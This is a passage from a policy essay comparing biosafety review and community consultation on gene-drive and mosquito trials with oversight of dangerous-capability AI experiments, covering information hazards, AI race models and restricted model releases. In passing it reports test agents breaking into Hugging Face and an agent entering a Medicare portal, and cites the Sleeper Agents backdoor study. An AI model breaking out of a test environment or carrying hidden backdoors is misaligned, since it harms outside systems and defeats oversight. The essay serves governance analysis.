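**Predictability.** P3CO depended on predicting what an experiment would create. That would work poorly for AI training, since OpenAI concluded only after training Astra that it could not rule out Critical ability. Elicitation is easier to classify because researchers are looking for a dangerous ability, but they can still misjudge side effects, as OpenAI did with its test environment. The 24-hour rule in the new biology policy usefully supplements prior review because it doesn't depend on predicting the result. A lab could similarly agree to stop and notify its reviewers whenever a model gets past a barrier or scores far above its expected range.

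The P3CO panel received about one project every two years, while the lab in the earlier example would send an AI board about 50 a year. P3CO's record is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could handle the number of AI experiments. It does suggest that choosing which studies to refer matters at least as much as reviewing them. If labs alone made that choice, they would have the same power over an AI board that NIH had over the P3CO panel. Auditing a random sample of the studies that labs did not refer, as the new biology board may do, would limit that power.

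The US government could impose P3CO because it was paying for the research. Frontier labs pay for their own experiments, so a rule attached to grants would miss nearly all of them. The Select Agent Program is a better precedent because it applies to anyone who possesses a listed pathogen. A similar law could require registration and inspections for any organisation, including outside testers, that holds a safeguards-off model above a certain level of ability. But listing can hinder useful work. CDC never listed the ordinary Covid virus during the pandemic because the paperwork would have slowed diagnosis and drug development. A list of dangerous models could similarly hinder security researchers who use those models for defence, and it would need constant revision.

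**Physical containment.** Kawaoka's staff wore respirators and two pairs of gloves, but an infected worker can still carry a virus home. Undark cites a report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that counted more than 300 laboratory-acquired infections in the first two decades of this century, eight of them fatal. An AI model can't infect staff, and digital barriers are quicker to check than physical ones. But a single wrong setting can defeat them, and an agent can reach thousands of systems before anyone notices. Staff could end the 2026 incidents by shutting the agents down, which isn't possible with stolen weights or a virus that has started to spread.

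The new biology board should finish a normal review within 90 days and an expedited one within 30. Scientists who apply for grants already expect to wait months. For an AI lab, 90 days would take up most of a release cycle, so a review that long would suit a large training run or a new test environment better than a single test.

### Whether "AI gain-of-function" is a usable category

Some people call dangerous capability experiments "AI gain-of-function research". The comparison is closest when researchers retrain a model to make it more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss to simulate an attacker. In these experiments, researchers deliberately give a known system a harmful ability and create something a thief could use. The P3CO panel's questions about benefits, alternatives and security would make sense for such a study.

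The term "gain of function" works much less well for AI development as a whole. Few biologists set out to make a pathogen more dangerous, but almost every training run is meant to make a model more capable, and better programming skill can also mean better hacking skill. Taken literally, the term would cover most of what frontier labs do. It also fits elicitation badly, because a better prompt may reveal an ability without adding one, and an uplift trial may leave the model unchanged.

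The label can also make a study sound more dangerous than it is. *Sleeper Agents* would count as gain-of-function because the researchers added a harmful trait, but the models had little ability to hurt anyone outside the laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were much more dangerous, but their evaluation was meant to measure hacking ability, not increase it. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research. A rule for "AI gain-of-function" might require review of the less dangerous study and miss both break-ins.

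American biosecurity policy doesn't settle how to treat AI. The 2026 policy allows purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once a proposal plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of federal agencies will monitor AI in biology, but that funding it is not banned. Someone could therefore use an AI model to design a more transmissible virus without needing the board's approval. A laboratory with no federal funding could then build the virus without that approval too, although other laws might apply.

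A narrower definition would be easier to apply to AI, because a lab would know before starting whether a study met it. Review could cover any study in which researchers retrain a frontier model to increase a listed dangerous ability, or both remove its safeguards and give it tools that could affect outsiders. The second condition would have covered the Hugging Face test if "could affect outsiders" included tools on a supposedly sealed network that no independent party had checked.

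## What happened when communities were asked about gene drives and similar trials

The officials who reviewed gain-of-function projects decided on the public's behalf. Gene-drive researchers have asked residents directly, mainly because a drive can spread far beyond the place that agreed to it. With ordinary inheritance, an animal with one altered copy of a gene passes it to about half its offspring, so a harmless alteration stays roughly as common as it was at release. A standard gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the offspring inherit it, and only animals with two unaltered copies can pass on an unaltered one. Assuming perfect copying, healthy carriers and random mating, the unaltered share of the gene pool squares with each generation, so 99% becomes 98%, then 96%, then 92%, and after nine generations it is below 1%. A few animals that cross a border can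 start the same process on the other side. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) points to a natural gene drive in fruit flies, the P element, which reached wild populations on six continents in the mid-twentieth century.

Nobody appears to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild. In November 2026, *Malaria control*, an explainer from the news site SciDev.Net, described the research as still "nearing Africa". The genetically modified mosquitoes in the Burkina Faso and Florida trials had no drive, and the mice researchers want to release on Nantucket would not have one either. The evidence about consultation therefore comes from milder experiments, whose effects should fade or stay on an island.

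### How a village in Burkina Faso agreed

Target Malaria is a non-profit research consortium, supported by the Gates Foundation, that wants to use a gene drive to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. It decided to work up to a gene drive in stages, starting with the release of sterile males. The first release was in Bana, a village in western Burkina Faso that had about 759 inhabitants in 2014, according to *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal*, the scientific report on the trial.

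*Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) is the project's own account of how it sought agreement from the village of Bana. Staff from IRSS, the Burkinabè institute that ran the research, first studied how the village made decisions. They held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions, some of them with young people and ethnic minorities. Many scientific terms had no equivalent in Dioula, the local language, so staff and villagers wrote a glossary together. Staff explained the plan with 22 poster-sized pictures and, because villagers had asked for more variety, a play. They also trained 43 young villagers to collect mosquitoes, and these workers passed on what they had learned.

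Some of this teaching worked. The share of people surveyed in Bana who believed that male mosquitoes transmit malaria fell from 78% in 2014 to 10% by 2019. That mattered because the project planned to release males, which do not bite.

The villagers and researchers discussed at length how to record the decision, because the villagers valued the spoken word and the researchers needed written evidence. The project team listed people who could speak for Bana, checked the list with the different groups in the village, and presented it at a village-wide meeting. The chief, a councillor and two officers of the village development council then signed a four-page form. They approved the release in 2018 and confirmed their approval verbally in 2019. No individual could refuse the release, although a household could refuse to let researchers collect mosquitoes indoors.

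The project also audited its own consultation in 2017, using 49 criteria and a team that included two Target Malaria staff and one outside expert. Four months before the release, IRSS surveyed all 130 households. Of the 126 people who answered a question about what was going to happen, 76 could describe it (Pare Toe and colleagues give this as 56%, but 76 of 126 is 60%). The others knew only that the mosquitoes were genetically modified. Yet 96% of respondents agreed to the research.

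So at least a third of those questioned apparently agreed to a release they could not describe. They may have trusted the researchers or their own representatives, as most people do with most technical decisions. But their inclusion makes the 96% weaker evidence of informed consent than it looks. Most of those surveyed were heads of household. The interviewers also worked for the institute that wanted to carry out the release, so some villagers may have been reluctant to object.

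On 1 July 2019, IRSS released about 6,400 sterile modified male mosquitoes and 8,500 unmodified siblings to learn how long they lived and how far they flew. The modified males were less fit and spread less widely than their siblings. Nobody expected the release to reduce malaria, and the project had told villagers so.

### What the critics objected to

Some Burkinabè residents said they did not want to be "guinea pigs", according to KFF's *The Telegraph Examines Testing Of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes In Burkina Faso*. The complaint has some merit, because the people of Bana accepted a small risk for a trial that offered them no protection from malaria. They knew this when they agreed, but the village is poor and 43 of its young people were trained for fieldwork, so it also had reasons to please the researchers.

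Pare Toe and colleagues reply that the critics never mention the ethics committee or the biosafety agency's public consultation, and so either don't know about these checks or don't trust them. They also concede that neither process publishes its findings before a study begins. This weakens their reply, because people can't be expected to trust a review they can't read. Experts who examined the consent process also asked who should set the standard for adequate consultation. In Bana, Target Malaria had written the checklist, though its ethics advisers reviewed it.

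### The government's halt in August 2025

The project's next strain also had no gene drive and produced almost exclusively male offspring. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved its release. Target Malaria (2025) says that a health ethics committee and the communities at its field sites had also agreed. On 11 August the researchers released about 16,000 mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan, another village in the same region.

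A week later, police raided IRSS, sealed offices and laboratories, and searched everyone in case researchers had mosquitoes in their pockets (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). On 22 August the government ended the project nationwide. Scientists killed the remaining mosquitoes, and a government team sprayed the village with insecticide.

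Accounts differ on why Burkina Faso halted the project. Patinvoh (2025), in *Burkina*, found no clear reason in the ministry's announcement. According to the abstract of Kupferschmidt's report, the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research, after a disinformation campaign against the project. National Daily's *Burkina Faso halts Bill Gates–backed genetically modified Mosquito program* lists ethical, ecological and sovereignty concerns, and connects the decision to the military government's harder line on foreign-backed organisations. T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025) attributes the decision to Russian influence. The North Africa Post's *Burkina Faso grounds Gates-backed mosquito project amid sovereignty, ethics row* (2025) reports that a coalition of local groups had warned of ecological risks and a lack of transparency.

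National politics probably mattered more than anything that happened in the villages. Target Malaria had concentrated its effort on the places the mosquitoes would reach, and its 2017 audit had already found that people at regional and national level understood the work less well than people in Bana. The project responded by increasing its information work at those levels. It might have gained more allies in the capital if it had done this sooner, but a government suspicious of foreign money might have closed the project anyway.

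The halt also shows how little protection formal approval can give. Target Malaria had its permits and lost them within six weeks, a reversal much like the one Anthropic faced over Claude Fable 5. Nakkazi (2025), in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research*, reports that the decision also disrupted the plans of scientists in Uganda who were working on their own modified mosquitoes.

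### Asking before the laboratory work on Nantucket

Kevin Esvelt put the argument for early openness into practice on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, two islands off Massachusetts with some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States. He consulted residents before the experiments began, whereas villagers in Bana were asked about a mosquito that already existed. Ticks often pick up the Lyme infection from white-footed mice, so Esvelt's team proposed releasing mice that inherit resistance to it.

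In June 2016 the researchers presented their options to about 30 people at a Nantucket health board meeting. The next month they spoke to health officials from Martha's Vineyard and to about 100 residents and visitors at a library there. They asked for choices on several points:

- **Protection:** whether the mice should resist Lyme disease, the ticks themselves, or both.
- **Source of the DNA:** whether to use only DNA from white-footed mice, or to add genes from other species.
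- **Method of introduction:** whether to release a very large number of mice, or to develop a local drive that would spread resistance from a smaller number and then run out.

The researchers ruled out a standard gene drive themselves, because it would probably have reached the mainland.

A show of hands favoured protection against both Lyme disease and ticks. In conversations after the meetings, a smaller majority seemed to prefer native DNA, which ruled out the proposed CRISPR-based local drive. The audiences were self-selected and nobody counted votes on the DNA question, but later meetings broadly confirmed both preferences, and the team followed them.

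The second preference made the project slower and the planned release larger. Antibodies from house mice and humans were already known, so using them would have been faster. A local drive would have needed far fewer mice. Without one, the team expected to release up to 100,000, Esvelt told WBUR in *One Step Closer To Making Mice That Fight Lyme, Scientists Ask Nantucket* (2017). The existing mouse population falls to about 50,000 at the end of winter.

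A simple calculation shows why so many mice are necessary. If each released mouse has two copies of the resistance gene and all the mice survive and mate equally well, two thirds of the gene copies in the combined population would confer resistance. The chance that a pup inherits none is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so about 89% of the next generation would have at least one. There is no gene drive to raise that share, but few wild mice arrive on an island to dilute it.

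Buchthal and colleagues, who include Esvelt, thought the residents' preference for native DNA probably rested on a mistaken belief that genes do not move between distant species. In their talks, they mentioned that a quarter of the cow genome came from snakes. They followed the preference anyway, reasoning that the environment belonged to the residents. Their willingness to accept a slower and more laborious design for a reason they did not share is good evidence that the consultation was sincere.

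Residents also pointed out possible ecological effects that the team had not anticipated. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* reports that each island's health board appointed a steering committee that includes a vocal sceptic. In 2017, the MIT Media Lab told residents that an independent safety board would report the results of any field trial to them, and that they would then decide about a release on Nantucket. The trial would take place on a small private island, so that Nantucket would not be the first place to try the mice.

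The residents' power to stop the project depends mainly on the researchers' promise. Esvelt told WBUR that the team was "still committed to walking away if the community ever says no", even though that would waste years of work. The chairman of Nantucket's health board, Malcolm MacNab, expected to put any release to the Town Meeting, where the island's voters decide local business. Federal regulators would also have to approve it.

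Nobody has yet tested the promise. In April 2026, *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention* described laboratory house mice that pass resistance to Lyme disease on to their offspring. The researchers had only recently worked out how to edit the white-footed mouse's genes, and the Nantucket release was still a proposal in June, according to FOX LA's *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* (2026).

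The islands were also an unusually easy place to try this. Residents are well educated on average, prominent scientists spend their summers there, and the towns have a long tradition of voting on local affairs in person. Almost everyone knows somebody who has had Lyme disease, so people had a reason to attend. Even so, Sam Telford, the team's tick specialist, had failed for decades to persuade islanders to commit to any other measure against ticks.

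### Two votes in the Florida Keys

Oxitec, a British company, breeds male mosquitoes with a gene that kills most or all of their female offspring. An earlier version of the gene killed nearly all offspring of both sexes. The company planned to release three million males with the earlier version at Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people near Key West. The target species, *Aedes aegypti*, carries dengue and Zika.

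In November 2016 residents voted on the plan in two non-binding referendums, for which Roen, in *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test*, gives these results:

| Who voted | For the trial | Against the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 (35%) | 419 (65%) |
| Monroe County, which covers the Keys | 23,218 (58%) | 16,912 (42%) |

Most of the county's voters lived outside the neighbourhood where the mosquitoes would be released, and they supported the release much more than the people who lived there. The result therefore depended on which group counted as the community.

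The local mosquito control board partly followed each vote, moving the trial out of Key Haven but keeping it in the county. Its chairman, Phil Goodman, told KFF Health News that Key Haven's voters had received bad information, but he expected the trial to move to another site in the county. The move came after a long delay. Oxitec replaced the mosquito with a newer version, federal and state regulators approved a test in 2020, and the board voted four to one to proceed. The Florida Keys Mosquito Control District's *Oxitec Mosquito Trial* lists a public comment period, a workshop and a webinar before that decision, but no second referendum, although the mosquito had changed.

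Releases began in spring 2021 at six private homes on Cudjoe Key, Ramrod Key and Vaca Key. The Miami Herald reported that about 12,000 mosquitoes a week were due to emerge for 12 weeks. *Up to 144,000 Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes Released in Florida Keys* (2021), by the Center for Food Safety, which opposed the trial, says residents did not learn which communities had been chosen until the Friday before. The hosts had presumably agreed, but their neighbours had no comparable chance to refuse.

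The trial seems to have gone well. Oxitec (2024) says that its mosquitoes reduced the local population of the species over three seasons and then disappeared on schedule. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, noted that the company had reported no adverse effects, which is somewhat reassuring, though the evidence comes from the company itself. A good outcome does not settle whether the board treated residents fairly. Key Haven's refusal kept the trial out of Key Haven, but it went ahead on other islands without anyone asking their residents separately.

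### Cambridge in 1976 and Alameda in 2024

The closest precedent for an AI lab is a city's review of laboratory research that involved no planned release. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings, called for a pause on the riskier experiments and had a panel of residents examine the question. None of the panel's members worked on recombinant DNA, and they included a nurse, an engineer and a man who ran a heating-oil business.

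The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board spent several months hearing scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with extra conditions, including training for laboratory staff, checks on the organisms they used, and a place for the community on each institution's safety committee. The following month, the city council put most of this into an ordinance, prohibited work that needed the highest level of containment, and set up a committee to oversee the rules.

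The ordinance applied to research regardless of who funded it, whereas P3CO, the federal review of pandemic pathogens introduced forty years later, did not cover privately funded work. The board argued that lay people should decide because questions of risk and benefit "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so a public review that imposed real conditions did not drive the field away.

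On 2 April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. They were testing equipment for marine cloud brightening, a proposal to cool the planet by making clouds reflect more sunlight. The spray was too small to affect the weather. City officials said they had learned of the experiment from the *New York Times*. In May the city ordered the researchers to stop because it said the work breached the museum's lease.

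Consultants hired by the city found no measurable health risk to the surrounding community, but in June the council voted unanimously against letting the experiment resume. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove that late notice caused the refusal, and some residents object to any attempt to alter the climate. Still, the late notice gave the council a grievance unrelated to the safety of salt water, and the researchers had little goodwill left by the time the consultants reported their findings.

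### The biodiversity convention's consent rule

The nearest thing to an international standard for consulting communities about gene drives is decision 14/19 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the member countries adopted in November 2018. It calls on governments to consider releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even for research, only when three conditions hold:

1. Scientists have carried out a sound risk assessment for that particular case.
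2. Measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm, as appropriate.
3. Where appropriate, those responsible have sought or obtained the "free, prior and informed consent" of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect, or an equivalent form of approval.

Consent is free if nobody has pressured the community, prior if it comes before the release, and informed if people understand what they are accepting. But the rule is weaker than those words suggest. "Sought or obtained" arguably allows researchers to ask, be refused and go ahead. How the rule applies depends on national law, decisions of this kind do not bind governments as a treaty does, and the United States has never joined the convention.

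The rule also covers only release into the environment, so it gives communities no say over laboratory work. Of the projects described here, only Mice Against Ticks asked residents as early as the laboratory stage, and it did so voluntarily. The releases in Burkina Faso and Florida did not fall under this part of the decision because none of the insects had a gene drive.

### Whether asking changed the trials or only their acceptance

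Nobody appears to have compared similar trials with and without consultation, so the evidence consists of individual cases, most of them written up by the researchers involved. In a 2018 article in *Science*, the bioethicist James Lavery was still calling for an evidence base on community engagement. The survey in Bana is among the most careful attempts at measurement, but it measured whether people understood and accepted the release, not whether their views had improved it.

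Villagers in Bana influenced who could sign for the village, how to record the decision and how staff explained the science. The project's account describes no changes they made to the mosquito or the release plan. By contrast, people on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard changed which genes the researchers would use and ruled out a method of spreading them. Cambridge's board added safety conditions, and Key Haven's voters changed the location.

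Kolopack, Parsons and Lavery (2015) examined another programme, in Queensland, Australia, which released mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to spread dengue. Residents, few of whom were experts, asked whether the bacterium could pass to people or other animals, and the scientists ran additional experiments to answer them, which produced new safety data.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. When IRSS imported mosquito eggs in 2016, other laboratories in the consortium had already developed the strain, so villagers could accept or refuse it but could not easily redesign it. Islanders in Massachusetts saw several proposed designs for the mice before any of the mice existed. With so few cases, other explanations are possible. For example, the islanders were richer and better educated, and could easily have found a lawyer or a rival scientist.

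### What carries over to AI

For each of these trials, the people most likely to be affected could be identified by where they lived. An AI lab usually can't identify the people its experiments might affect that way, so a residents' board in its home city could not speak for most of the people at risk.

A lab could also easily avoid local restrictions. Alameda could stop the cloud experiment because the city controlled the lease on the site. A city can similarly attach conditions to a data centre's permit, but a lab that objects can run the test on computers elsewhere the same day. Only a national government, or several acting together, could enforce a refusal.

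The split between Key Haven and Monroe County could recur with AI, since the owners of the systems most at risk might refuse a test that the wider public would accept. The Florida mosquito board avoided the conflict by moving the trial, and a lab could do the equivalent by running its test on a sealed network.

Consultation can also take years. Target Malaria worked in Burkina Faso for seven years before the release at Bana. In the Keys, Oxitec's mosquitoes were first released nine years after the first town hall meeting about them, and Nantucket has been discussing its mice for ten years. No lab could consult for that long about an elicitation study that lasts a few days.

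Cambridge needed less than eight months because its board set the conditions for a whole class of research in the city and left safety committees to apply them to individual experiments. This is a precedent for having a citizens' panel set general rules for AI tests instead of approving them one by one.

Nantucket's approach would also work for AI experiments. The researchers offered residents a choice between designs and explained the drawbacks of each, so people did not need to understand gene editing to express a useful preference. A panel on AI could similarly choose between a hacking test on a sealed network and a more realistic one that exposes strangers to some risk. It could also decide that a test agent must never be able to reach certain systems, such as those of hospitals. The panel would need to make these choices before the lab builds its test environment. Once the environment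 exists and a new model is ready to test, the panel, like Bana, could only accept or reject what other people had already designed.

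## Whether advance notice leaks capability

Esvelt's team could describe its Lyme-resistant mice to islanders because nobody can do much harm with that description. A lab that tells outsiders about a planned hacking or biology study takes a greater risk, because somebody might pass the news to a rival lab, which then works faster, or to a criminal, who learns what to try.

### Two notices for one study

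A notice might reveal that the lab thinks a result is possible, that it is trying to get that result, when it expects to finish, and how it is doing the work. The method is usually worth far more than the rest, because a working one could save somebody months. Labs already publish lists of the dangers they test for, so a rival learns almost nothing from hearing that another lab will measure hacking ability. A date is worth a little more, because a new round of tests often means a new model is nearly ready.

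Suppose a lab wants to know whether a model without its refusals helps untrained people plan work with a dangerous virus. It could send out this notice:

> Next quarter we will measure whether a language model without its usual refusals helps untrained people plan laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Participants will write plans but will not handle biological material. The model will run on machines with no internet connection. Six staff members will have access to it, and we will delete it afterwards. Two outside biosafety specialists have read the full protocol.

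Or it could send this one:

> We will retrain the model on [a named set of laboratory protocols], because in our pilot this removed most of its errors at [the step where novices usually fail]. Participants will use [a named software tool] and the prompts in the appendix.

An official could judge from the first notice whether the participants might infect anyone and whether the model could escape. The second would help someone who wanted to make a downloaded model more dangerous, and it doesn't describe containment. Some reviewers need the method, as METR did when it advised on OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment, but someone who only wants to know whether the network is sealed doesn't need the prompts.

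### Bostrom's information hazards

Esvelt's term for plans that could help someone do harm, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, applies it even to true information that has not spread yet but might, and sorts such hazards into types, several of which apply to a notice:

- **Data hazard:** specific data create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The second notice would contain data of this sort.
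- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb.
- **Attention hazard:** the information is already public, but someone points to the part that matters. An attacker has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a list of what defenders fear most shortens the search.
- **Competitiveness hazard:** a competitor gains an advantage without meaning anyone harm, for example by learning a release date.

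Bostrom adds that merely showing something can be done makes imitation more likely. A notice sent before an experiment is safer in this respect than the announcements labs already make afterwards, because the lab does not yet know the result and so demonstrates nothing. Attention hazard is harder to avoid. A public register that listed the pathogen for each planned biology study would show readers what specialists find most worrying, so the public version should name only a broad category.

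Hiding things clumsily can also backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. If a lab normally published notices and then blacked one out, readers would guess that this was the study worth spying on. Short notices in a standard form would make that study harder to identify.

Bostrom also considers a country far ahead in military technology. It may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, and secrets may leak faster as its lead grows. Inventing the next generation early would then help its enemies get the same weapons sooner without making the country safer. A lab in that position should worry more about the training run than about the notice, because the run creates the capability that could leak. But Bostrom presents this as a possibility, and the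 catalogue does not estimate how common any of these harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

### How knowing a rival's strength can raise the risk

Information can do harm even if it helps nobody build anything, because it can change how hard labs race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

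The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With n equal teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. In return, it accepts a slightly greater chance of disaster whenever it wins, which happens 1/n of the time. Gain and loss balance when:

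s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Now suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability. All that matters is the gap between the leader and the team in second place. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to the leader's level minus the gap, and its payoff would be that lower number. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader can make overtaking pointless by choosing:

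s = gap / e, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With a gap of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

In an intermediate case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Strong teams then expect to win and take precautions, while weak teams take risks. The strongest team always wins, so the outcome is dangerous only when every team is weak.

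The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, µ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When rivalry is fierce, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. If rivalry is milder and cutting corners matters more than skill, publishing every team's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own. In both cases, it is safest if no team knows even its own capability, but labs can't choose that because they constantly test their own models.

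In both columns, the biggest increase comes when teams learn their own capability, before anyone has told a rival anything. Taken literally, this would be an argument against testing at all, but capability in the model means skill at building AI, which a hacking test measures only indirectly. The model also leaves out the main benefit of such a test, which is finding a danger in time to guard against it.

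### When disclosure lowers the risk

In that model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or powerful AI. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, then:

chance that state 1 wins = exp(m × k₁) / [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

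The number m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% if m is 6. As m becomes very large, luck disappears and the results match those of the earlier model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure can make a race between states safer or more dangerous. If states learn that they are far apart, the laggard may try less hard, but if they learn that they are nearly level, both may cut corners on safety. Disclosure is riskier than each state knowing only its own strength when enmity is high and small leads nearly always win. It is safer when luck matters more, because even states that know they are level then gain less from cutting corners. In one worked example, with enmity at 0.9, the switch comes when m, which sets how much a lead matters relative to luck, is about 6.

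The paper illustrates these situations with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the two countries were close in space technology, and the Americans launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a similar race.

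These cases were not selected to test the theory, and other explanations fit them too. The missile case is still relevant to notices because Khrushchev's claim was false and nobody could check it. If an inspector both sides trusted had reported the true number, the Americans would have had less reason to hurry. A lab's notice would work better if an embedded assessor could confirm its capability claims.

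It is unclear which version suits AI labs. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a lead to be more decisive when a technology is a new version of an existing one, as most frontier AI models are, which is a reason to keep capabilities secret. But both models assume that one competitor wins a single prize, while in 2026 several labs repeatedly overtook one another and all kept their customers. Losing a round matters less when another follows in two months, so labs should be less desperate than the models assume.

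Both models also let each team choose its own level of safety, and prior review would limit that choice. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the chance of disaster would be at most 10%, whatever the teams knew about each other.

The race models are about information on who is ahead. A containment plan reveals almost none of it, but expected capabilities and planned computation, two items on Belfield's list for governments, reveal a lot. If labs are closely matched and hostile to each other, those two items belong in a confidential notice, and the containment plan can be public.

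### GPT-2 and GPT-4

The best-known attempt to limit what rivals and criminals could do with a new language model began on 14 February 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. It used a staged release instead, making larger versions available as it learned how people used the smaller ones:

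| Date in 2019 | Version released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion |

On 22 August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size as the full version. They estimated that it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. OpenAI released the full version 75 days after their copy came out, and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

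Gokaslan and Cohen had more than an announcement to work from. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published a paper describing the model and how it collected the training text, so they knew that the method worked and roughly what to do. Withholding the method too would have done more to slow imitators, but it would also have made the work harder for outsiders to check.

By March 2023, OpenAI was more guarded. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computation used, citing both competition and safety. The accompanying system card discussed what OpenAI called acceleration risk, the danger that a launch would make rivals hurry and lower their safety standards. Expert forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would a quieter publicity campaign than the one for GPT-3, an earlier model. OpenAI had by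 then spent eight months on safety work, and it launched without the further delay. It also warned that keeping quiet has limited effect once people can try a striking new ability for themselves.

These were forecasts, and nobody could check them by repeating the launch. Anthropic and Google released models comparable to GPT-4 about a year after it came out. Copying GPT-2 took six months, but GPT-4 cost far more to train, so secrecy about the method explains only an unknown part of the difference.

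Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues judge in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that GPT-3 probably sped up its imitators through publicity, technical insights and the open-source tools that followed. They also note that a lab can publish withheld information later but can never take back what it has published. This favours starting with a sparse notice and adding details if a reviewer needs them. A notice is a much smaller event than a launch like GPT-3's, though, because it comes with no product to try and, if the lab is careful, no technical paper.

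### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a different kind of restricted release, meant to give defenders a head start. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model.

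Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard about it. One of them, Google, competes with Anthropic in training frontier models. Anthropic evidently thought a rival could use a model and learn how good it was without learning how to build it.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

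Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, fared worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic said it was probably missing some fixes and expected many more, since most of the reports were recent. It still expanded the programme, announcing on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join, from industries such as power, water and health care. It also predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

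The first rival had taken about three weeks to appear. On 30 April, Willison (2026), a software developer, noted that Britain's AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that it was already available to everyone. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences.

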